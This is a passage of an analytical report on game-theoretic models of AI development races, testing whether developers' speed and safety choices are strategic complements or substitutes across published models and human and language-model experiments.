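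The failure appears when a subsidy covers only one year. A first-year subsidy pulls purchases forward, so second-year investment falls while both stocks rise. Ordering by stocks also has a gap, shown in the fourth row. A subsidy only in the second year makes waiting attractive, which lowers the return to first-year arms, so the theorem about policy doesn't apply to it, though it does apply to the subsidy in both years.

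The order also affects whether the set of feasible plans meets a requirement of supermodular games. If two plans are feasible, the plan that takes the larger entry from each in every year must be feasible too, and so must the plan that takes the smaller. Milgrom and Roberts check this for stocks, and their example of a set that fails is two numbers with a capped sum. A developer with a total budget of 1 for two years faces such a cap. It can spend everything in the first year, $(1,0)$, or in the second, $(0,1)$, but taking the larger entries gives $(1,1)$, which is over budget. In cumulative spending, the same two plans are $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, and taking the larger entries gives $(1,1)$, which is the first plan.

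Chips last for several years, so the same mistake is possible in a model of developers who buy them. A negative cross-partial between one laboratory's purchases this year and its purchases next year is not evidence of how it responds to another laboratory.

### What each racer takes as given

A Nash equilibrium requires each player's action to be best given the rival's, so the equilibrium can depend on which variable counts as the action. In the earlier race with $s(x) = e^{-x^2/2}$, the only equilibrium has both racers at speed 0.5. Recording the lead did not change this race, but committing to a lead changes both speeds. If player 1 commits to a lead $d$ and adjusts its speed to keep it, player 2's chance of winning is fixed at $1 - F(d)$. More speed would only add risk, so player 2 chooses zero. Player 1's best lead is then 0.40, which raises its payoff from 0.44 to 0.55 and lowers player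 2's from 0.44 to 0.40.

Competition in quantities and competition in prices differ in the same way. Let two firms sell similar products at no cost, with prices

$$p_1 = 12 - q_1 - \tfrac12 q_2, \qquad p_2 = 12 - q_2 - \tfrac12 q_1 .$$

If each firm takes the other's quantity as given, firm 1's best reply is $q_1 = 6 - q_2/4$, so quantities are substitutes. Prices are complements if each firm takes the other's price as given, because the best reply is then $p_1 = 3 + p_2/4$. Relabeling the variables does not turn one game into the other, since firm 1's price depends on both quantities. When the rival's quantity is fixed, selling one more unit lowers firm 1's price by 1. When the rival's price is fixed instead, the rival sells half a unit less in response, so firm 1's price falls by only 0.75 and firm 1 has more incentive to sell the extra unit.

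| What firms 1 and 2 set | Quantities | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| quantity, quantity | 4.80 and 4.80 | 4.80 and 4.80 | 23.04 and 23.04 |
| price, quantity | 4.62 and 5.54 | 4.62 and 4.15 | 21.30 and 23.01 |
| price, price | 5.33 and 5.33 | 4.00 and 4.00 | 21.33 and 21.33 |

In the middle row, firm 1 lowers its price when firm 2 raises its quantity, while firm 2 raises its quantity when firm 1 raises its price. Because the slopes have opposite signs, reversing one player's order doesn't make the game supermodular. The same demand system can therefore produce a game of strategic substitutes, a game of strategic complements, or a game that is neither.

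*Price Competition vs. Quantity Competition* (1985) finds four types of equilibrium when demand is certain and firms simultaneously choose whether to set a price or a quantity, and at what level. They exist because each firm, given what it expects of its rival, is indifferent between the two. If firm 2 sets a quantity of 4.80, for example, firm 1 earns 23.04 whether it sets a quantity of 4.80 or a price of 4.80. Firm 1's choice still changes the demand that firm 2 faces. When demand is uncertain, the choice also matters to firm 1, because a fixed price and a fixed quantity lead to different sales if demand is higher than expected.

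Firms are no longer indifferent if they can commit to one type of contract beforehand. Singh and Vives (1984), in *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly*, show that the quantity contract is then a dominant strategy when the products are substitutes, and the price contract when they are complements. In the table, firm 1 loses about 1.7 by switching from quantity to price, whichever variable firm 2 sets. Häckner (2000), in *A Note on Price and Quantity Competition in Differentiated Oligopolies*, warns that such results are sensitive to the number of firms. With more than two firms selling complements, prices may be higher under price competition than under quantity competition if quality differs a lot.

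### A budget or a release date

Contest models usually let the players choose spending. Menezes and Quiggin (2009), in *Markets for Influence*, ask what happens if they choose something else. In their contest, players buy influence at a price that rises in proportion to the total bought, and each player's chance of winning is its share of that total. In a race between laboratories, influence could stand for the time of scarce researchers. When wages go up, a laboratory with a fixed budget hires fewer researchers, while one committed to a release date still has to hire as many as the date requires.

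Two laboratories competing for a prize worth 1 together spend half of it if both fix their budgets and a third if both fix the number of researchers. With three laboratories, the shares are two thirds and one half. Hiring drives up wages, which has the added benefit of shrinking a rival's team if the rival's budget is fixed. A rival with a fixed headcount pays the higher wages and keeps its team, so aggressive hiring achieves less. Menezes and Quiggin find that competition over the price offered for influence uses up the whole prize.

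The slopes differ too. With budgets as the actions, this is the ratio contest with additive costs, in which identical players' best replies are flat at the equilibrium. With $x$ and $y$ as the numbers of researchers, player 1's payoff is

$$\frac{x}{x+y} - x(x+y), \qquad\text{with cross-partial}\qquad \frac{x-y}{(x+y)^3} - 1 .$$

At equal headcounts this is $-1$, and each laboratory's best headcount falls by a fifth of any small increase in the other's. So laboratories that choose headcounts play a game of substitutes near the equilibrium, with the same technology, prize and labor market.

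Menezes and Quiggin argue that modelling an interaction as a contest does not by itself justify any particular choice of variable. They suggest that the justification could come from the rules, as in chess, from someone who designed the contest, as a seller designs an auction, or from a game with several stages that underlies the one-shot model. AI developers have no such rules or designer, so the justification would have to come from an underlying multi-stage game.

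### Developers who can observe and revise

A variable that a player can change before its rival responds is a poor choice for what the rival takes as given. In *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, Kreps and Scheinkman (1983) let firms first choose how much to produce and then, once the amounts are public, compete in prices. Under mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium outcome is still the one from quantity competition. Judd (1989) reports in *Cournot Versus Bertrand* that Davidson and Deneckere later showed that this result depends on which customers are assumed to be left when one firm runs out.

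In Judd's model, firms set both price and output in every period and keep inventories. Whether one-shot price or quantity competition approximates this better depends on the firms' costs. Prices come closer to those of price competition when marginal cost doesn't depend on the firm's current or past output. The quantity model does better when adjusting output is expensive or marginal cost rises steeply, but adjustment costs must be fairly high for its predictions to dominate.

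Adjustment costs can reverse the direction of a firm's response to its rival. Vives and Vravosinos describe a result by Jun and Vives (2004) for two firms that compete repeatedly in prices, which are complements within a period. If changing production is costly, higher production by one firm today leads its rival to produce less tomorrow. If changing prices is costly instead, a higher price today leads the rival to charge more tomorrow.

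An AI developer's computing capacity is the closest match to the production capacity that firms fix in advance in Kreps and Scheinkman's model. A data center takes a long time to build, and rivals can usually learn of it before it opens. But a developer can bring a release date forward or put it off at short notice. An analyst who treats the date as a commitment can badly misjudge the race, as a made-up example shows.

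Two identical firms can adopt a new technology. A firm earns 4 a year while only it has the technology, 2 a year once both have it, and nothing without it. Adoption costs 40 today, the cost falls continuously at 10 percent a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Suppose first that each firm commits to an adoption date at the start. A firm's best date is 13.9 years from now if its rival adopts before about 9.8 years, and 6.9 years from now if its rival adopts later than that. Early adoption is therefore a strategic substitute. In equilibrium, one firm adopts after 6.9 years and the other after 13.9, with payoffs of 5 and 2.5 respectively.

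If the firms can watch each other and act at any time, the firm due to go second would adopt just before 6.9 years, because it would rather go first. The other firm would then want to go slightly earlier still, and so on back to 2.9 years, when going first and going second are both worth 2.5. One firm adopts then, and the other still waits until 13.9 years. The first adoption comes four years sooner and the leader's advantage disappears, though no cost or profit has changed.

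In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) draw this contrast with Reinganum's model of adoption, in which firms commit to dates and must adopt at different times. They prove that the threat of being overtaken equalizes payoffs between two firms, but not generally among three or more. If the gain from going first is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late, but the gain in the example is too large for that.

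Whether firms can revise their research spending doesn't always matter. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* observes that in most earlier models firms commit to whole paths of spending, as countries do with arms in Milgrom and Roberts's model. In Reinganum's patent races, this commitment makes no difference, because past spending doesn't affect the current chance of success. The complementarity found in such races doesn't depend on secrecy or binding budgets. Once progress accumulates, a firm has reason to watch its rival. If firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a follower may catch up before the leader can respond.

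A developer typically learns of a rival's release at once, but learns of an unreleased model late or never. Between releases, each developer therefore has to guess its rival's research effort, so a game in which each side fixes its own effort may be a fair approximation. Choosing a release date is closer to the preemption game, because each developer can still change its date after seeing what the other has done.

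## AI race models under these tests

Papers on AI races usually report how much risk developers take in equilibrium. Fewer report how one developer responds when another speeds up, so for most of the models below, the sign of that response has to be calculated from the payoffs. Signs without a named source were calculated for this report from the published payoffs or simplified versions of them. The higher action is always racing, or spending less on safety.

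### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) introduced the oldest of these models. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's system avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between the teams.

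Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how capable either of them is. Write $x$ and $y$ for their speeds, meaning 1 minus their safety levels, and $b = 1-e$ for the loser's share. Team 1's payoff is

$$F(x-y)\,(1-x) + b\,[1-F(x-y)]\,(1-y),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of the difference in capability. At an interior best reply, the first-order condition reduces the cross-partial derivative to $(1+b)f - f'F/f$, where $f$ is the density of $F$. If $F$ is log-concave, the subtracted term is at most $f$, so the cross-partial is at least $bf$ and never negative. Speeds are therefore complements whatever the loser keeps. For example, if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the loser gets nothing, both teams choose a speed of 0.5. If one of them moves to 0.6, the other's best reply rises to 0.53.

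The result changes when capabilities are public. A team that trails by $\Delta$ can win only by setting its safety at least $\Delta$ below the leader's. Against a leader with safety $s$, winning gives it a payoff of about $s-\Delta$, while losing gives it $(1-e)s$. The trailing team therefore undercuts a leader whose safety is above $\Delta/e$. If the leader's safety is below that threshold, the trailing team prefers to lose, and every losing speed gives it the same payoff. As the leader speeds up by lowering its safety, the trailing team first speeds up by the same amount, then drops back to a losing speed. No rescaling of payoffs removes this drop.

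*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* credits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman with showing that too much knowledge of a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely. The threshold $\Delta/e$ may explain this. A leader that knows it is only slightly ahead can't raise its safety above $\Delta/e$ without giving its rival a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

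### Compute that developers own or buy

Later models let developers divide their resources between speed and safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) for a study of compute prices and safety subsidies. In such a race, a developer's best reply can depend on whether it already owns its compute or pays for each unit.

In a made-up race, two firms each put $x$ units of compute into speed and $z$ into safety. A firm wins with probability equal to its share of total speed, its system survives with probability $z/(1+z)$, and the loser gets nothing. In one version, each firm has a fixed stock of 11.24 units. In the other, each firm buys compute at a price of 1 per unit, and the prize is worth 40. Both versions have the same equilibrium.

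| | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium in both versions | 7.76 | 3.47 |
| Best reply if the rival's speed rises to 10, fixed stock | 7.93 | 3.30 |
| Best reply if the rival's speed rises to 10, compute bought | 7.41 | 3.13 |

A faster rival makes the firm less likely to win, so safety is worth less to it. A firm with a fixed stock of compute then shifts compute from safety to speed. A firm that buys its compute cuts back on both, because less safety also makes speed less valuable. The payoff is a product when the stock is fixed, and buying compute subtracts a cost from that product.

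With fixed stocks, a government that subsidizes the more careful developer makes the other one slightly less careful. One extra unit of compute for firm 1 raises its speed by 0.73 and its safety by 0.27 in equilibrium, and its rival responds by moving about 0.06 units from safety to speed.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. They find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, total speed rises, and so does the risk of doom once AGI arrives.

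Total speed can rise with the number of firms whether each firm speeds up or slows down in response to faster rivals. Let $n$ firms share a pool $R$ equally, win in proportion to their speed, and survive with a probability proportional to their safety spending. If the loser gets nothing, speeds are complements, meaning each firm speeds up when its rivals do. Total speed is then $R(n-1)/(2n-1)$, which rises from a third of the pool with two firms to two fifths with three. Suppose instead that a disaster costs a firm a fixed sum whether or not it wins, and that each unit of safety spending lowers the expected loss by $k$. For a prize $V$ and a large enough pool, total speed is $V(n-1)/(nk)$. This also rises with $n$, but with three or more firms, each firm slows down when another speeds up.

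Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving the technology has negative expected value for them. The log test can apply to such a race only if payoffs are measured from the worst outcome, as in the next model.

### A moratorium between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each either pause the development of superintelligence or race towards it. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. A racing state has a safety level $s$ of 0.85, which means a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, and a pausing state has a safety level of 1. The win probability is logistic in the capability gap. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by $e^{B}$, where $B = (1-s)/\sigma$ and $\sigma$ measures technological uncertainty. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth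 $1-W$, and a catastrophe is a loss of $C$ for each state.

The table shows one state's payoffs when the two states are equally capable. It uses $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, as in the paper's main case, and a catastrophe cost of 3.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.500 | −0.185 |
| Race | 0.327 | −0.025 |
| Gain from racing | −0.173 | +0.160 |

The second difference, which is the gain against a racer minus the gain against a pauser, is 0.333. For equally capable states it works out in general as

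$$(1-s)\left(P^R - \tfrac12\right)\left[\,2(1+C) - W\,\right],$$

where $P^R$ is the chance of winning when racing against a pausing rival. This is always positive, so racing is a strategic complement. When $C = 3$ there are two pure equilibria, one in which both states pause and one in which both race, and each state prefers the first. The paper calls this the world of Trust.

Its other thresholds show how wide the range with two equilibria is. The next table gives their values, computed for equally capable states at the paper's three sets of parameters.

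| Winner's advantage $W$ and uncertainty $\sigma$ | Pause against a pauser if $C$ exceeds | Pause against a racer if $C$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 and 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

Between the two thresholds, a state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In the first row, a state that fears a catastrophe eight times as much as it values victory would still race if its rival did.

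The plain test can fail when one state is behind. Suppose the gap is 0.2, with $W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $C = 1$. The laggard gains 0.145 by racing against a pauser but only 0.068 by racing against a racer. These are decreasing differences. For the log test, add $C$ to every payoff, which makes a catastrophe worth zero. The best replies stay the same, but this test fails as well. (Adding a constant never affects the plain test, but it can affect the log test, so the choice of zero is part of the test.)

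But the laggard races in both cases, so its best reply doesn't fall. In terms of $1+C$, the threshold for pausing against a racer is $se^{B}$ times the threshold for pausing against a pauser, whatever the capability gap. At the paper's parameters this factor is 3.8 or 1.8, so a state that races against a pauser also races against a racer. If the factor were below 1, racing would help so little that no state with $C \ge 0$ would race against a pauser. So in this model racing is never a strategic substitute, even at parameters where both the plain test and the log test fail.

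In Subversion, one of the paper's four worlds, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. With a gap of 0.2 and $C = 2$, each would make the same choice whatever the other did, so their actions differ because one is ahead and the other is behind. The outcome is therefore not a counterexample, even though it matches the pattern one would expect from substitutes.

Policies that discourage one or both states from racing therefore work as they do in a supermodular game. This would not hold if a racing state paid a fixed cost instead of risking a catastrophe. The laggard would then gain less from racing when the frontrunner raced, and for some values of the cost it would race only if the frontrunner paused.

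### Three laboratories on the boundary

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each of $N$ laboratories chooses the share of its compute that goes to capability research, and a larger share makes it arrive earlier. A logistic contest over arrival dates awards a prize $\Pi$. Every laboratory also has a stake $B$ that it keeps if it loses, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys everything.

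The earlier boundary for a loser who keeps part of the prize applies here, and for identical laboratories it gives the paper's own condition for complements, $\Pi/B > N(N-2)$. In terms of a laboratory's chance of winning $p$, its best reply rises with a rival's speed when

$$p \;>\; \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1+\Pi/B}}.$$

In the paper's baseline, $\Pi/B = 3$, so the boundary between complements and substitutes is a one-third chance of winning. Three identical laboratories each have exactly that chance. Each one's response to a small change by a rival is therefore zero, and the race is neither one of complements nor one of substitutes.

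Large changes have an effect, though. If one laboratory drops far behind, each of the other two has nearly an even chance of winning, and the percentage gain in its expected payoff from arriving a month sooner is about a tenth smaller than before. The other two therefore slow down, and the paper computes by how much, starting from a race in which all three laboratories put 50 percent of their compute into research.

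| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability | Catastrophe probability if all three adopt the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Without any restraint, the probability is 75 percent. Even in the last row, one laboratory acting alone achieves only 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would bring, because its rivals also hold back, but not by enough.

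If one laboratory sped up instead, each of the others' chances of winning would fall below a third. Speeds are strategic substitutes in that region, so the others would slow down in this case too. Each laboratory's best reply therefore peaks where all three are equally fast. Best replies have the same shape in a ratio contest between two identical contestants with additive costs, but here the shape results from what the losers keep.

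The reading depends on numbers the paper chose for illustration. If the prize were four times the stake, the boundary would fall to 31 percent and the three laboratories would be complements. With a fourth laboratory, they would be complements only if the prize exceeded eight times the stake. In the paper's calibration with four laboratories, all of them are at the 95 percent limit on research, so slight restraint by one wouldn't change what the others do. Measuring speed by arrival date instead of research share makes no difference, because it reverses the order for every laboratory at once.

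The paper also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately and all work from one shared frontier. It shows that laboratories then slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Their contributions are perfect substitutes because each laboratory wants the average research share to reach a particular level, so if one adds a unit, another would take a unit away. Of the arrangements in the paper, this one has the clearest strategic substitutes and also slows independent laboratories the most.

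### Firms that can watch each other and pause

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). The race has no final winner. Firm $i$ earns a flow of profit $e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$, with $\alpha > \beta > 0$, which rises with its own capability $A_i$ and falls with its rival's capability $A_j$. A safety threshold advances at a constant speed $g$ below one. While the more capable firm is beyond that threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Development has no direct cost.

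If firms had to commit to a plan at the start, the tests would apply directly. Suppose both firms begin at the safety threshold and choose between racing forever and pacing forever, where pacing is Fudenberg and Koh's term for advancing at speed $g$. Take $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $g = 1/2$ and a discount rate of 3, as in one of their examples, but assume the hazard is constant whenever a firm is past the threshold.

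| Hazard | Gain from racing if rival paces | Gain from racing if rival races | Payoff if both pace | Payoff if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.156 | +0.132 | 0.400 | 0.435 |
| 0.9 | +0.017 | +0.088 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 1.2 | −0.030 | +0.074 | 0.400 | 0.313 |

A firm always gains from racing against a committed racer, because the rival's speed exposes it to the hazard anyway. Against a committed pacer, it races only if the hazard is below $(1-g)\alpha$, which is 1 here. The best reply therefore never falls when the rival switches from pacing to racing, although in the first row the gain from racing does. In the middle row, each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if both paced.

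The middle row changes when firms can watch and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing can be an equilibrium once the effective hazard, a summary of the risk that a race brings, reaches $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, or 0.5 in the example. It is an equilibrium for both firms to race in every situation only if the effective hazard is no higher than $(1-g)\alpha$, or 1 in the example. Between 0.5 and 1, both pacing and racing can be equilibria.

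In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it draws level, whether the leader races or pauses. The leader chooses when to let it catch up. If the leader is not too far past the safety threshold, it may stop and wait for both the threshold and its rival. If it is very far past, it may race forever. Once the firms are level and close enough to the threshold, they wait for it to catch up and then pace together. While the leader waits, its rival runs at full speed, but the leader waits because it expects the rival to slow down later.

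Waiting achieves much less against a rival that races in every situation. In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and a firm starts slightly ahead. It gets 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then resuming the race, so it races. When the effective hazard is above 1, a firm that is ahead does better by briefly holding the frontier back, even though its rival keeps racing. Racing in every situation therefore stops being an equilibrium, although two firms committed to fixed plans could remain stuck in it.

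Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn of each other's progress late. A new model becomes visible, and starts to produce profit and risk, only after a fixed lag. Each firm paces until it sees something suspicious, then races. At intermediate risk, this strategy works only if the lag is short. For the middle row of the table, their condition gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time, enough for a cheating firm to build a lead of 0.30 units of capability before its rival responds. Here a firm races when its rival races because its strategy is to punish cheating, and neither reversing an order nor taking logarithms of the profit flow would reveal this response.

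### People in a safe-or-unsafe race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had pairs of participants play as rival companies in a race with payoffs set by the researchers. In every round, each player chose Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them one and a half. Safe paid 1 if the rival chose Safe and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe, while Unsafe paid 2.4 and 2 in the same cases. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied split it.

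In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), winners and tied winners then risked a setback that wiped out their entire payoff from the race, including earnings from the rounds. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players who finished behind did not face this risk. A winner's payoff therefore has the product form.

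The table compares two simple plans, always Safe and always Unsafe, to show how much this matters. It gives the expected gain from choosing always Unsafe.

| Cap on setback risk | Gain if the rival is always Safe | Gain if the rival is always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +50.4 | +55.8 |
| 60% | −10.4 | +21.8 |
| 90% | −46.8 | +1.4 |

The second column exceeds the first by 53.6 times the cap because, as in the earlier product races, a player who is less likely to win has less to lose. If a setback had cost a fixed sum, the gain from Unsafe would have been 62.6 minus the expected penalty in both columns, and a player's better plan would not have depended on the rival. The complementarity in this experiment therefore comes entirely from the rule that a player who suffers a setback loses everything.

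At the 90 percent cap, a player can also benefit from losing, because losers face no draw. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player who starts with one Safe move and then copies the rival loses by half a step but earns 16.6, compared with 6.8 from always playing Unsafe. This fits the experimenters' finding that, among four simple strategies, starting Safe and then copying is the only equilibrium at that cap.

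They recruited 471 people through Prolific and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. The data supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Unsafe play was about equally common at the caps of 60 and 90 percent, and participants' risk attitudes, measured separately, did not predict their choices.

Players responded most clearly to the rival's last move. In a regression that controlled for the cap, race position and each player's own last move, a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position had about 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. The preregistered mixed-effects model gives weaker evidence, with odds about 1.3 times as high (p = 0.057). That model lets each pair have its own overall tendency to play Unsafe, so part of the apparent copying in the first regression may come from differences between pairs.

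Falling behind had a less consistent effect than the title suggests. In the fullest regression, a player one step further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just played Safe (coefficient −0.30, p = 0.048), though leaving out first-round choices raises the p-value to 0.11. If the player had just played Unsafe, being further ahead made another Unsafe choice more likely, with summed coefficients of about +0.17 if the rival had played Safe and +0.20 if the rival had played Unsafe. So players who were behind took more risk mainly when both had just played Safe. These analyses were exploratory, and the experimenters warn that past moves depend on the whole history of play, so the estimates are associations, not causal effects.

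### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven commercial language models play the same two-player race, with 60 player records for each model, and compared their play with the human data. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent.

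The AI models also differed in what they responded to. In a statistical model that predicted each choice from the state of the race, the opponent's last move was the strongest predictor for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, with about half of the predictive weight. The strongest predictor was the gap in progress for GPT-5-nano and the cap on risk for two Gemini models. Two AI models with similar rates of Unsafe play could therefore respond quite differently to a faster rival.

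The researchers also ran races with three to five players. With their payoffs and a cap of 60 percent, adding a third player makes always playing Unsafe better than always playing Safe, whatever the others do, because three players who all stay Safe get only a third of the prize each. In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 20 percent of rounds when leading or tied for the lead and in 33 percent when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as a risk-taker, it instead played Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about 85 percent of the time regardless of its position.

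These results are doubtful evidence of strategy. In a separate test of whether a model can follow the game, Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. The test covered only this small model, which was not one of the seven. Pham and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

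Neither experiment can show whether real developers' efforts are complements. The researchers chose the payoffs, including the rule that a player who has a setback loses everything, and that rule determines whether efforts are complements in the game. Participants who respond to these payoffs as predicted would support the theory of best replies, but not the assumption that a laboratory's losses take the same form. A laboratory that loses a fixed sum in an accident, or pays its researchers whether it wins or not, faces a different game, in which the same people might behave differently. Participants may also copy an Unsafe move out of habit or resentment, which would look the same in the data as a best reply. Learning which payoffs developers face would require evidence about the developers themselves, such as which costs end when a rival wins and how much a laboratory in second place keeps.

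### The models side by side

In the table, "rises" means that a player's best reply rises or stays the same when a rival speeds up.

| Model | Action and number of players | Disaster risk and loser's payoff | Best reply | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Safety level; any number (sign computed for two) | Winner's system only; loser keeps $1-e$ | Rises if capabilities are unknown | Public capabilities, which make a trailing team give up |
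| Race with compute split between speed and safety, the setting of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (made-up version) | Compute for speed and for safety; two | Own system only; loser gets nothing | Speed rises with a fixed stock of compute | Buying compute by the unit |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources for speed and for safety; several | Risk falls with safety spending | Either sign fits their result on fragmentation | Whether a disaster costs a share of the expected prize or a fixed sum |
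| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Race or pause; two | Winner's system only; loser keeps $1-W$ | Rises at all parameters with $C \ge 0$ | A fixed bill for racing, which can make the laggard's reply fall |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Research share; three in the baseline | Any system destroys everything; loser keeps $B$ | Flat at the baseline | A larger prize makes it rise; a fourth laboratory makes it fall |
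| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed at every moment; two | Set by the more capable firm and shared; both earn until disaster | Rises between fixed plans | Nothing, for these two plans; with observation, it depends on who is ahead |
| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* | Safe or Unsafe in each round; two | Winner may lose everything; loser keeps earnings from the rounds | Rises between the two simple plans | A fixed penalty, which removes the response |
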